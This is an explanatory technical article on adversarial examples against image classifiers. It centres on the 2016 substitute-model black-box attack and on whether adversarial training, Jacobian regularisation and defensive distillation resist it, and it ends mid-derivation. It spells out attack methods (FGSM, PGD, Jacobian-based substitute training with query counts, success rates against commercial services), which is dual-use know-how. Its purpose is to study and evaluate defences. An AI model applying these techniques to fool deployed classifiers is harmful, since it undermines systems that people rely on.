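# Adversarial training, Jacobian-based regularisation and defensive distillation as defences against substitute-model attacks

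## Adversarial examples and the three defences named in 2016

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it but a person would not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a neural network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly, and found one that was hard to see for every network and every image they tried.

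Early methods for finding adversarial examples needed access to the model's internals. In February 2016 a group of researchers demonstrated an attack that did not. The attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples on it, and sends them to the target model, which often makes the same mistakes. The researchers also wrote that three existing defences (adversarial training, Jacobian-based regularisation and defensive distillation) applied to their attack, but they had not tested any of them. Explaining why this claim was risky requires some technical background.

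### What a classifier computes

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Much of the early work used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels. That makes 784 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1, and ten classes, one per digit. A neural network turns the 784 numbers into ten raw scores, the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities F:

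F_i(x) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_l exp(z_l / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. At that setting, logits of 5, 2 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of about 95%, 5% and under 1%. At T = 10, the same logits give roughly 43%, 32% and 26%. The ranking and the predicted class stay the same, but the probabilities are much softer.

The loss measures how wrong the model is on one input. The standard choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class, so it is about 0.05 if that probability is 95% and about 3 if it is 5%. Training calculates how a small change to each of the network's weights would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

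An attacker can hold a model's weights fixed and compute the input gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each input value changes. For an MNIST image, it has 784 entries, one per pixel. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value, so for MNIST it has ten rows and 784 columns. With cross-entropy loss, the input gradient is the correct class's row of the Jacobian of the probabilities, divided by minus that class's probability. Large entries in either mean that a small change to the input changes the output a lot.

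### Why tiny changes add up

A simple classifier can tell a 7 from a 3 by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the products. If the total is positive the answer is "7", and if it is negative the answer is "3". Suppose that all 784 weights have size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and that an attacker may change each pixel by 0.1. The attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one (ignoring that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1). Each change raises the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but the 784 changes together raise it by 3.92. An image that started at −2, an 88% probability of being a 3, ends at 1.92, an 87% probability of being a 7.

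Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form of this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an input has n values, such as pixels, and the weights have an average size of m, a change of ε to each value moves the score by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of values, while the change to each one stays at ε.

The attacker's choice of signs matters a great deal. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.14, a twenty-eighth as much as when the attacker chooses the signs. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

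For a linear classifier the argument is exact, and it bites: Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%, and drove the error to 99% by changing each pixel by 0.25. For deep networks it was a hypothesis. Designers build these networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such parts are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that the networks are therefore too linear to resist the same trick. They tested the guess with an attack that treats the network as if it were linear around the input. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

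x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, L the loss, and ∇ₓ L the input gradient. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack needs only one gradient calculation. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

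Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back whenever it is further than ε from the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random points near the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

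### Budgets, access and accuracy

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attacker may make to any one pixel. What counts as small depends on the images. Digital images usually store each colour value in steps of 1/255, and a common budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.03. MNIST digits allow a much larger budget because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits easily at ε = 0.25. Some studies instead count how many pixels the attacker changes, by any amount, and results under one measure do not carry over to the other.

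The attacker's change to an input must be limited to some budget, since a large enough change will turn any image into something else. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples are unavoidable without such a limit, and that it is more useful to ask how much change the attacker needs. The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. A defence that works in the full sense enlarges this margin.

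FGSM and PGD, as written above, need the target's weights to compute the input gradient. An attack that uses the target's weights and gradients is a white-box attack, and one made without access to them is a black-box attack. When a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, the literature calls the target an oracle. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, also sorts attacks on a trained classifier into white-box and black-box, with a separate heading for transferability.

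Transfer is what makes the substitute attack possible. An adversarial example transfers when it was made on one model and also fools another, and the transfer rate is the share of examples that do. Szegedy and colleagues saw this from the start. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, trained networks on each, and found that a relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples made on one network also fooled networks that had learned from the other half. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, three of the people behind the substitute attack, stated the general condition: the two models may differ in architecture and in training data, so long as both perform the same task. (Some papers call the substitute a surrogate.)

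Researchers score a defended model on clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has changed them within the budget. Robust accuracy is usually much lower. A 2023 model for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in a hundred classes, is at the top of one of the tables on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. It has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

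Clean accuracy can be measured directly, but robust accuracy depends on which attacks have been tried, and a better attack can only lower it. The runner-up in the same table scored 44.78% against the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, which put it ahead of the leader, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 42.25%. A defence can therefore score well even if it stops only the attacks in the test.

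### The three defences

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, and keeps generating new ones as the model changes. Ordinary training does not require a model to resist such inputs, so this method adds that requirement. Szegedy and colleagues tried it first, and Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to reduce the computation it needs.

Jacobian-based regularisation adds to the training loss a penalty that grows with the size of the Jacobian or of the input gradient. The penalty is meant to make the outputs change little around each training point, so that an attacker needs a larger and more noticeable change to the input to reach another class. Gu and Rigazio built an approximate form of it into their deep contractive network.

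Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The method trains one network at a high softmax temperature, then trains a second network of the same architecture, at the same temperature, on the first network's probabilities instead of the plain labels. Those probabilities carry information about which classes resemble each other, such as when a 7 looks a bit like a 1. The hope was that a network trained on them would be smoother and would leave an attacker smaller gradients to work with.

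The distillation paper also contains an assumption that later caused problems. Papernot, McDaniel and their co-authors knew that adversarial examples transfer between networks and that a skilled attacker could train a substitute. Since an outsider could approximate the target anyway, they considered it acceptable to study an attacker with direct access to the defended network. This is sensible if an attacker with direct access is always at least as dangerous as one without it. That must be true of an attacker who uses every possible method, because they can also train a substitute, but it may not hold for one who only runs a single standard gradient attack on the defended network.

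### "Such solutions apply to our settings"

The second version of the paper that introduced the substitute attack, posted on 19 February 2016, put defences outside its scope. It named adversarial training, Jacobian-based regularisation and defensive distillation and stated, "Such solutions apply to our settings", but included no experiment to support this claim.

There is a decent case that these defences should help against substitute-model attacks. A defence changes the target model, and every input has to go through that model, wherever the attacker made it. If training has enlarged the model's margin, adversarial examples from any source should fail more often. There was also some evidence for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that an adversarially trained network misclassified far fewer of the examples made on an ordinary network than the ordinary network did.

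Jacobian-based regularisation and defensive distillation both act on the target's gradients, which an attacker with a substitute does not use. If a defence flattens those gradients without moving the boundary between classes, an effect later called gradient masking, FGSM run directly on the target fails because it has no usable gradient. The undefended substitute still has usable gradients, and adversarial examples made on it may cross the target's unchanged boundary.

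Later versions of the paper replaced the reassurance with tests. The researchers tested adversarial training and defensive distillation, which they chose as the two defences with "the greatest empirical success so far". They reported that their attack got past distillation at every temperature they tried, and past adversarial training that used small perturbations but not large ones. They concluded that making a model robust only to "infinitesimal" changes is a kind of gradient masking, and that an attack using a substitute model can evade it.

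They did not test Jacobian-based regularisation, but their argument seems to apply to it too. In the distillation paper, Papernot and colleagues had objected that Jacobian penalties do not solve the problem because they constrain the model only very near the training examples. They also thought such penalties made training computationally demanding. Together, the two arguments suggest that a Jacobian penalty should fail against a substitute-model attack, much as distillation did.

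However, Gu and Rigazio found that attacks needed larger changes to succeed on their penalised networks than on the same networks without the penalty. If the margin had grown, the penalty would also help against substitute-model attacks. But they made their adversarial examples on the defended networks themselves with a gradient-based attack, which can need a larger change either because the nearest wrong answer is further away or because the penalty has made it harder to find.

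## How an attacker builds and uses a substitute model

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates an attack by an attacker who knows little about the target. The target is an oracle that returns only the label of the most probable class for each input. The attacker never sees the probabilities, the architecture or the training data, but knows the task (reading handwritten digits, say) and what an ordinary input looks like.

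### The training loop

The attacker builds the substitute in rounds:

1. Collect a small seed set of ordinary inputs, for instance ten images of each digit.
2. Pick an architecture that suits the input, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send each new input to the target and record the label.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the inputs and labels so far.
5. Make one new input out of every existing one, using the substitute's Jacobian, and go back to step 3.

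After a few rounds the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and sends the results to the target.

Most of the ingenuity is in step 5. Papernot and colleagues called it Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, and it turns the current set of inputs S into a set twice as large:

S_new = S ∪ { x + λ · sign(J(x)[O(x)]) : x ∈ S }

Here O(x) is the target's label for x, J(x)[O(x)] is the row of the substitute's Jacobian for that label, and λ is a step size, 0.1 in most of the experiments. An entry in the row is positive if brightening that pixel would raise the substitute's probability for the label. So the new image is the old one with every pixel moved by λ in the direction that raises this probability.

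The input gradient is this row divided by a negative number, so each new image is the result of a backwards FGSM step. Such a step leads away from the boundary, at least on the substitute, which makes it a slightly odd choice for learning where the target's boundaries run. Papernot and colleagues argued only that a substitute needs the most examples along the directions in which its output changes fastest.

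They later found that reversing the step every few rounds gave a closer copy. After nine rounds, a neural-network substitute agreed with a neural-network target on 89.28% of test images, compared with 78.01% without the reversals. In the reversed rounds, the attacker is in effect making adversarial examples for the current substitute and having the target label them, which seems a good way to find where the two models disagree. The researchers instead attributed the improvement to clipping, which undoes part of the step when repeated steps in one direction push pixels past the valid range.

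### Why random queries failed

An attacker with unlimited queries could copy the target perfectly by querying it on every possible input. Even if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, a number with 237 digits. Papernot and colleagues tried random inputs instead, using Gaussian noise, but the substitutes did not learn. They attributed this to the noise being unlike the inputs that the target was built for.

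That explanation is plausible. A random image looks like television static, and the target's label for it carries almost no information about where the target separates 4s from 9s. The attacker needs to know that boundary in the region where real digits lie. The seeds are real digits, and every new image is within λ per pixel of one the attacker already had, so the queries stay in roughly the right region.

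It also helps that the labels always come from the target. The first substitute trained against a commercial service, using only the seeds, classified just 24.86% of test digits correctly, so its Jacobian can't have been much help in choosing new queries. But a poor choice wastes a query at worst, because the next substitute still trains on the target's own label for that point.

### Counting the queries

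An attacker has reason to limit queries, because they cost money, count against quotas and can reveal the attacker. Each round doubles the substitute's training set, and only the new inputs need labels, so the total number of queries equals the size of the final set. Starting from 100 seed inputs, six rounds take 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 queries. Ten rounds would take 102,400, more than the number of images in the MNIST training set.

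Papernot and colleagues limited the number of queries with reservoir sampling, which draws a fixed number of items from a list so that each has the same chance of being chosen. They let the training set double for the first three rounds, then extended only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round. Ten rounds therefore took 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600 queries. Sampling reduced the substitute's agreement with the neural-network target from 89.28% to 82.90%, which was still above the 78.01% of the basic method.

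### The tests

The researchers attacked models on three commercial services, MetaMind, Amazon and Google, and one model that they trained themselves. Each service trained a classifier on a customer's data and then used it to answer queries. The researchers uploaded MNIST training images under their own accounts and left the training to the provider, so unlike in earlier experiments with adversarial examples, they did not know the weights or training method of these models. They trained their own model on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a set of small colour photographs of 43 kinds of sign. For each target, they used FGSM on the substitute to perturb 10,000 test images, then counted how many the target misclassified.

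| Target | Target's clean accuracy | Seeds | Misclassified at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, digits | 94.97% | 150 MNIST test images | 84.24% |
| MetaMind, digits | 94.97% | 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad | 78.72% |
| Own network, traffic signs | not given | 500 or 1,000 test images | 64.24% to 69.03% |
| Amazon, digits | 92.17% | 100 MNIST test images | 96.19% |
| Google, digits | 92% | 100 MNIST test images | 88.94% |

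The Amazon and Google figures are for a logistic-regression substitute (a linear classifier with a softmax) after 800 queries. For MetaMind, Papernot and colleagues report 6,400 queries alongside the 84.24% result, but that number matches a run starting from the hundred trackpad digits. The same six rounds starting from 150 images would take 9,600 queries.

The MetaMind substitutes classified digits poorly. The one behind the 84.24% misclassification rate had an accuracy of 81.20%, and the one that started from trackpad digits had 67.00%. In the traffic-sign test, adversarial examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as those from two others with 71.42%, or better. An attacker evidently needs only a classifier that errs in the same directions as the target, even if it isn't a good one. The next section discusses why that happens.

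The target can be any model that returns labels, not just a neural network. The substitute must be differentiable, because the augmentation uses its Jacobian. Papernot and colleagues built substitutes for five kinds of model, including nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees. After ten rounds, the substitutes agreed with most of these targets on 77% to 83% of test images. Decision trees were the exception, possibly because their output changes in jumps rather than smoothly.

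### How far the 2016 results go

These rates slightly overstate the attack's success, because they include images that the target would have misclassified anyway, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for Amazon and Google. A more serious limitation is that all three commercial tests used handwritten digits and a large perturbation. A change of 0.3 turns a black pixel dark grey and a white one light grey, which leaves a digit readable but visibly dirty. The success rate depended heavily on the perturbation size, ε. Against a convolutional network that the researchers trained locally on MNIST, 22.35% of adversarial examples succeeded at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. However, at ε = 0.5 an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey, so a high success rate there means very little.

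The traffic-sign experiment is a better test in one respect, because the perturbations may be smaller. The researchers had rescaled the images by their standard deviation, and if ε is in those units, 0.3 is at most 0.15 of the full brightness range. But the seed sets were larger, and by the doubling rule six rounds would take 32,000 or 64,000 queries, while the target was trained on 35,000 images.

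The type of model Amazon used explains why its figure, 96.19%, is the highest. According to Amazon's documentation, the service trained a multinomial logistic regression. The argument that tiny changes add up is exact for such a model, and the substitute was also a logistic regression, so the result is weak evidence about deep networks. The researchers could not find out what type of model Google used.

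They also described the effect of the substitute's architecture as limited, which seems to understate it. In their comparison of nine architectures at ε = 0.4, the share of adversarial examples that fooled the target ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. The best substitute copied the target's own architecture and the three worst had no convolutional layers, so knowing roughly what kind of network to use did help.

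### Substitutes since 2016

Much of the later research drops the training loop. An attacker can download a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and use it as the substitute for a target that does a similar job, without sending any queries beforehand. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred such attacks and tested them under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 (about 0.06, a fifth of the budget in the 2016 tests) and usually ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the substitute. They measured how often eight ordinary and five defended models misclassified the resulting images.

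Wang and colleagues report that single-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50, the substitute model, on 49.2% of images. Taking ten smaller steps raised that to 99.6% but lowered the success rate on every other ordinary model, for instance from 54.6% to 36.5% on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. The extra steps fit the adversarial example to peculiarities of the substitute. Nearly all the methods in the review are ways to avoid this, and Wang and colleagues sort them into six classes.

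The last column of the table below gives the strongest method in each class, with Wang and colleagues' rates averaged over four vision transformers. These are a newer type of image network that splits a picture into patches and relates them to one another. All the substitutes in these rows were convolutional networks, so the column measures transfer to a different kind of model.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Best average on four transformers |
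|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | How the attack combines gradients, for example by carrying over momentum or averaging over nearby points | 82% |
| Input transformation | The image before each gradient calculation, by resizing, shuffling or mixing it | 95% |
| Objective function | The loss, so that the attack disrupts the network's internal features as well as its final answer | 74% |
| Model-related | The substitute's weights, or the way gradients flow back through it | 82% |
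| Ensemble | The number of substitutes, attacking several at once | 71% |
| Generation-based | The method itself, training a second network to produce the perturbations | 79% |

A ten-step attack with momentum, the baseline for most of this work, has a success rate of 23% on the same four transformers when it uses one convolutional substitute. Averaging the outputs of four convolutional substitutes raises the rate to 54%. This is the clearest evidence for using several substitutes. A change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one.

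The 95% figure is not typical, since it comes from a single method and the runner-up in its class reaches about 80%. The median gradient-based attack averages about 45% over all thirteen models, including the substitute itself, where success is nearly certain. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer methods did worse than an older one, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers.

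All these rates are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. Forcing one particular wrong answer is much harder. Attacks using the simple average of four substitutes succeeded 54% of the time on the transformers when untargeted, but less than 1% of the time when the attacker chose the class. The best method in the review still had a targeted success rate of about 74%.

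An attacker without real images or a suitable public model has another option. In 2020, Zhou, Wu and colleagues, in *DaST*, trained substitutes entirely on synthetic inputs. A generator network turns random numbers into images, the target labels them, and the substitute D learns to reproduce the answers of the target T. The generator trains against the substitute. If d measures how far apart the answers of T and D are, the substitute minimises d, while the generator minimises

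e^(−d) + 0.2 · L_C

The first term shrinks as the disagreement grows, so the generator learns to produce images on which the substitute and the target still differ. The second term, L_C, penalises images that fall outside the requested class, because otherwise the generator tends to produce only a few classes. Computing L_C properly would require the target's gradients, so Zhou and colleagues used the substitute's instead.

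Zhou and colleagues tried it on an example digit classifier on Microsoft's Azure platform, and 98.35% of their adversarial examples fooled it. The attack took 20 million queries, some 3,000 times the 6,400 of the 2016 attack. The target was also weak, with 91.93% accuracy on MNIST, and Zhou and colleagues called it too simple. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, the version that saw only labels did much worse. With the same multi-step attack, its adversarial examples succeeded 28.42% of the time, against 59.18% for an ordinary network trained on the target's own training images. When the target also returned probabilities, the synthetic-data substitute did about as well as the ordinary network, at 59.71%, even though its own accuracy was only 25.15%.

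There are too many possible substitutes for a defender to test a model against all of them. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that full coverage is computationally infeasible and propose testing with a small, deliberately varied set. By a standard similarity measure, at least one substitute should respond to inputs much as the target does, and at least one should respond quite differently. Cox and Bunzel have not tested this scheme. Any evidence that a defence stops substitute attacks covers only the substitutes tested, and a more effective one may exist.

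### Attacks that only query the target

Some black-box attacks use no substitute. Score-based attacks use the target's probabilities or logits, and decision-based attacks use only its labels. Both search for an adversarial example by querying the target, separately for each image.

If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate the input gradient by raising and lowering one pixel at a time and watching the output. That takes two queries per pixel, or 1,568 for a single gradient on an MNIST digit, so some methods save queries by trying random changes to the image and keeping the ones that help. If the target returns only labels, the attacker usually starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping it misclassified throughout.

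Training a substitute takes many queries up front, but the attacker can then use it to produce any number of adversarial examples, while a query-only attack needs new queries for every image. On the Azure digit model, Zhou and colleagues ran a decision-based attack that always succeeded and used an average of 671 queries per image, and a score-based attack that succeeded 40.51% of the time and used an average of 297. At 671 queries per image, the 6,400 queries used to train the substitute in the 2016 attack would be enough to attack about ten images, and the 20 million used by Zhou and colleagues about 30,000 images.

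Researchers use "black-box" for both substitute-model and query-only attacks, but not always consistently. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define a black-box attacker as one who can only observe the target's outputs, whereas Wang and colleagues also include attackers with no access to the target at all. The difference matters when researchers report a defended model's "black-box accuracy", because a model might resist every adversarial example made on a substitute and still be vulnerable to a query-only attack. Given enough queries, such an attack can follow the target's real decision boundary, so it doesn't need examples to transfer from another model.

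### A guarantee and its assumptions

None of the attacks described so far is guaranteed to work. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) combine a substitute model with repeated queries and prove that, under certain assumptions, this finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds.

One method builds a new substitute for each image x. The attacker takes the few hundred images closest to x from a larger pool, has the target label them, and trains a small network on them. The attacker then uses a gradient attack to search for an image z that fools the substitute and differs from x by at most δ at any pixel, and sends z to the target. If the target makes the same mistake, the search ends. Otherwise, the attacker adds z to the training set with the target's label and trains the substitute again. The next candidate's distance from z can be at most t times the distance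 between the last two candidates, where t is slightly below 1.

The proof rests on that shrinking distance. After j rounds, consecutive candidates are at most t^(j−1) · δ apart. Suppose that the substitute's outputs can change by at most γ per unit of pixel change, and that on every training image its top class leads the runner-up by more than 2c. Once the distance between two candidates falls below c/γ, no output can differ by as much as c between them, so the substitute must put both in the same class. The new candidate fools the substitute, so that class is wrong. But the previous candidate is in the training set, where the substitute reproduces the target's labels. So the target must have given the previous candidate the wrong label too, and the attack has already succeeded. This happens at the latest when

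t^(j−1) · δ ≤ c / γ

The theorem's key assumption is that the attacker can always find a candidate that fools the substitute. If the target classified every image within δ of x correctly, no adversarial example would exist, and the substitute would keep learning correct labels until the attacker could no longer find a candidate that fooled it. The theorem therefore guarantees that the target will eventually be fooled only if the attacker can keep fooling a substitute that matches the target on every image queried so far. Chistyakova and Pautov consider the assumption achievable with a suitable substitute and leave weakening it to future work.

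The bound is also loose at their settings. With t = 0.99, the distance halves about every 69 rounds. They allowed at most 500 queries per image and used 300 for the initial training set, which leaves about 200 rounds. The guarantee would apply within that limit only if shifting every pixel by about 4/255 could not change any of the substitute's outputs by more than c, and ordinary networks are usually much more sensitive than that. So their 100% success rate, on 100 images for each dataset and target, is better read as an empirical result than as a consequence of the theorem.

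The attack did well in tests. With only labels from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its largest pixel change averaged 0.153, compared with 0.180 for the best query-only attack under a similar limit. Both averages are still large, at more than twice the 16/255 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The 0.153 average is also larger than Chistyakova and Pautov's starting search radius of 0.125, so either the radius varied or the two numbers are in different units. On CIFAR-10 the averages were smaller, between 0.05 and 0.07, but still above the common perturbation limit of 8/255.

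## Why examples transfer, and what a defence must change

In the 2016 tests, a substitute that misread a third of the digits still produced adversarial examples that fooled the target, so the two models must share something other than accuracy. They may share the signs of their input gradients. FGSM's change to an image depends only on these signs, so it would make the same adversarial example from any two models whose signs matched on that image.

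### Comparing gradient signs

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, a later version of the paper on the substitute attack, checked how closely the signs are related. For each image they computed the target's gradient signs and the substitute's, 784 of each. For any one pixel, let p be the share of images on which the substitute's sign is positive, q the share on which the target's is, and r the share on which both are. If the two models' signs had nothing to do with each other, r would be close to pq. With N images, the test adds up the deviations over all the pixels:

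χ² = Σ (rN − pqN)² / (pqN)

Papernot and colleagues used a test with 729 degrees of freedom, so unrelated models should score around 729. Two sets of random signs scored 596. The substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, which chance does not plausibly explain.

The scores are large because they grow with the number of images, but the agreement they reflect is modest. If the test used the 10,000 MNIST test images, every sign was positive about half the time, and all pixels agreed equally often, then a score of 61,403 corresponds to agreement on about 59% of signs, and 88,813 to about 61%. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

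Even a small excess of correct signs can matter because the tiny changes add up. In the first section, the linear classifier's score moved by 3.92 when the attacker chose all 784 signs correctly at ε = 0.1. With 59% of the signs right and 41% wrong, the score would still move by 18% of that, or about 0.7, while random signs typically move it by 0.14.

The test is a poor guide to which substitute works best. The substitute with the target's own architecture scored lowest, but its adversarial examples transferred best. This may be because the formula squares each deviation, so a substitute whose signs reliably opposed the target's would also score high. Pixel-by-pixel plots were more informative. Agreement was highest in the centre of the image, where the digits are, and grew as the attacker trained the substitute for more rounds. Substitutes with lower transfer rates had fewer pixels on which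 they often agreed with the target.

### Size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, estimated how much harm a transferred example should do. In this calculation, ε limits the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Bars around a quantity, as in ‖∇ℓ‖, mean its length in the same sense. For a small change, the target's loss ℓ rises by roughly the change times the input gradient, summed over the pixels. An attacker who spends the whole budget along the substitute's gradient therefore raises the target's loss by about

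Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' input gradients. A white-box attacker follows the target's own gradient, so cos θ is 1. At a cosine of 0.25, the substitute attack does a quarter of that damage, and at 0 it does none.

The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues name, the size of the target's input gradient and the alignment of the two gradients. The third is the variability of the substitute's loss, meaning how much the loss at a given point changes when the attacker retrains the substitute on a fresh sample of data. If this variability is high, an attack that maximises the substitute's loss may find a peak that the target's loss doesn't have.

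They tested this on two tasks, telling handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting Android malware. For the digits, the target was trained on 5,900 images and the substitute on 5,900 others, and the attacker made no queries. They used a complex and a simpler version of each of six kinds of model, including support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees).

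Among the models that have gradients, the simpler version of each kind had smaller input gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. The simpler versions were also better substitutes on average, and worked about as well with a fifth of the training data. The more closely the substitute's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer the substitute attack came to the white-box attack in the errors it caused.

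This analysis has limits. An attacker can't compute the alignment, because that requires the target's gradients. Gradient sizes are comparable only between models of the same kind. The complex logistic-regression model, for example, had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. The neural networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 50 or 200 units.

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, transfer between large networks depended heavily on the pair of models. A ten-step attack with momentum, run on a ResNet-50 substitute, fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 57.9% of images, but fooled the vision transformer ViT on only 14.5%. A difference in alignment would explain that gap.

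### Features that models share

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the alignment between the gradients of separately trained models to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker makes the worst change the budget allows. They claim that ordinary photographs contain many useful features that aren't robust. These are patterns that predict the class well, that people don't notice, and that a small change can reverse. Training rewards accuracy, so networks learn to use these patterns. Two networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar patterns, and a change that reverses them causes errors in both.

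In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked another class at random, and changed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the new class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, nearly every image in the resulting set looks mislabelled. New networks trained on this set reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, unaltered photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

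A second version of the experiment makes it unlikely that the network learned from faint but robust evidence for the new label that had leaked into the images. In this version the new class depended on the true one, so that every dog was relabelled as a cat, for instance. The visible features now pointed consistently to the wrong answer, and a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing on the real test set. The trained network still reached 43.7% accuracy on that test set.

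To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a mislabelled dataset they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. The theory predicts this correlation, but five data points are only weak evidence for it.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer, and a network could not learn a good classifier from them. That fits the explanation of transfer, but it also means that a model can have weaknesses of its own. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several groups that set out to rebut the main result of Ilyas and colleagues ended up replicating and extending it.

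"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a version of the CIFAR-10 training set rebuilt to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images, with no defence, produced a network with substantial robust accuracy. A defence can therefore work by changing which features a model relies on, and this should also protect the model against substitutes that exploit features it no longer uses.

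### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies agree that transfer depends on the pair of models, but they disagree about what ordinary networks share. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between classifiers of fake or manipulated media was strongly associated with shared pretraining, meaning that both detectors started from the same general-purpose network before learning their own task. If that holds more widely, a company that builds its classifier on a public network gives attackers free access to a well-aligned substitute.

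*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image different classifiers are sensitive to. The similarity was consistently positive between adversarially trained classifiers, even across architectures, and near zero if either classifier was ordinary. Transfer followed the same pattern. Plain PGD transferred between adversarially trained models about as well as OPS, an attack built for transfer.

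The near-zero similarity between ordinary classifiers is a problem for the theory that they share fragile features. They may share less than Ilyas and colleagues thought, or a map of sensitive regions may miss patterns spread thinly across the image. The weak transfer between ordinary classifiers is less surprising, because many-step attacks like PGD tend to overfit to the substitute.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that adversarially trained models share a weakness. Using integrated gradients, a method that gives each pixel a share of the credit for a model's output, it found that these models respond more to whole objects than to local texture or background. The paper suggests that perturbations aimed at such general features will disturb many other models too. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier attack methods,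 in which changes to basic visual features such as edges transferred better than changes tuned to one model's decision boundary.

*Defense That Attacks* also reports that examples made on adversarially trained models fool diverse targets, whereas *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that they transfer weakly to ordinary models. Both findings can't hold in general, though differences in budget or scoring may explain some of the conflict.

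### The margin

The loss is an awkward measure of a defence, because it depends on the model's confidence as well as on where its boundary lies. The logits allow a cleaner calculation. Let g be the gap between the logit of the correct class and the logit of some other class:

g(x) = z_correct(x) − z_other(x)

The model answers correctly as long as this gap is positive for every other class. Near x, a small change alters the gap by roughly the change times the gradient of the gap. The most efficient change points straight against that gradient, and over a distance d it lowers the gap by d · ‖∇g‖. The gap closes when

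d ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

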